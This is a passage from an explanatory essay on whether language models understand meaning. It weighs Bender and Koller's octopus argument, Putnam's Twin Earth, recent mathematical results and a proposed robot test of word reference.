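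But the same is true of what goes on in people's heads. Mandelkern and Linzen recall the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and written the same books, yet their words for the liquid referred to different substances. Nobody infers that their words were meaningless. Their dealings with the liquid around them fixed what the words referred to, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that a model needs dealings of its own. Identical weights can't settle that claim, because it is about a model's connections with the world.

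### The failures that did not last

Current models easily add three and five, give sensible advice about bears, and predict the output of many short programs without running them. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they can pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. Bender and Koller had predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of that test. They also reasoned that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say, but they overlooked how much a network can do with sequences it has never seen.

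The strongest results are in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The systems could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them, so the results count heavily against predictions that such systems would fail at novel reasoning. They also count against Bai's claim that prediction falls short of genuine logical reasoning, at least if it is meant as a limit on what trained systems can do. They are less decisive against Bender and Koller's argument about learning from form alone, because developers had trained these systems on checked answers as well as text.

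Good answers are only one kind of evidence that a model understands language. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this behavioral evidence as extensive, evidence about what a model's internal states encode as growing, and evidence about whether the model uses those states as sparse. The evidence of use is better for board games, where researchers have decoded the position of the pieces from a model's activity and changed its next move by editing that internal position. The textbook lists no studies of linguistic understanding in models that act with tools, although tool use is one of the main reasons to think that current models are no longer like the octopus.

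*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) credits Bender and Koller with identifying the central problem, whether or not their critique succeeds: fluent language doesn't settle what words refer to. Proofs don't settle it either, because a computer can check a formal proof by applying rules to strings of symbols, whether or not the symbols refer to anything. Finding a proof takes far more than checking it, and is good evidence that a system has grasped how mathematical concepts relate to each other, but it is no evidence that the system's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

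One possible test is to ask a robot controlled by the model to pick a coconut out of a basket of fruit. The octopus couldn't do that, and success would show that the system can connect the word with the thing. Failure would show less, because a word can refer to things its speaker can't recognize. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points at a beech and calls it an elm, the statement is false because "elm" still refers to elms.
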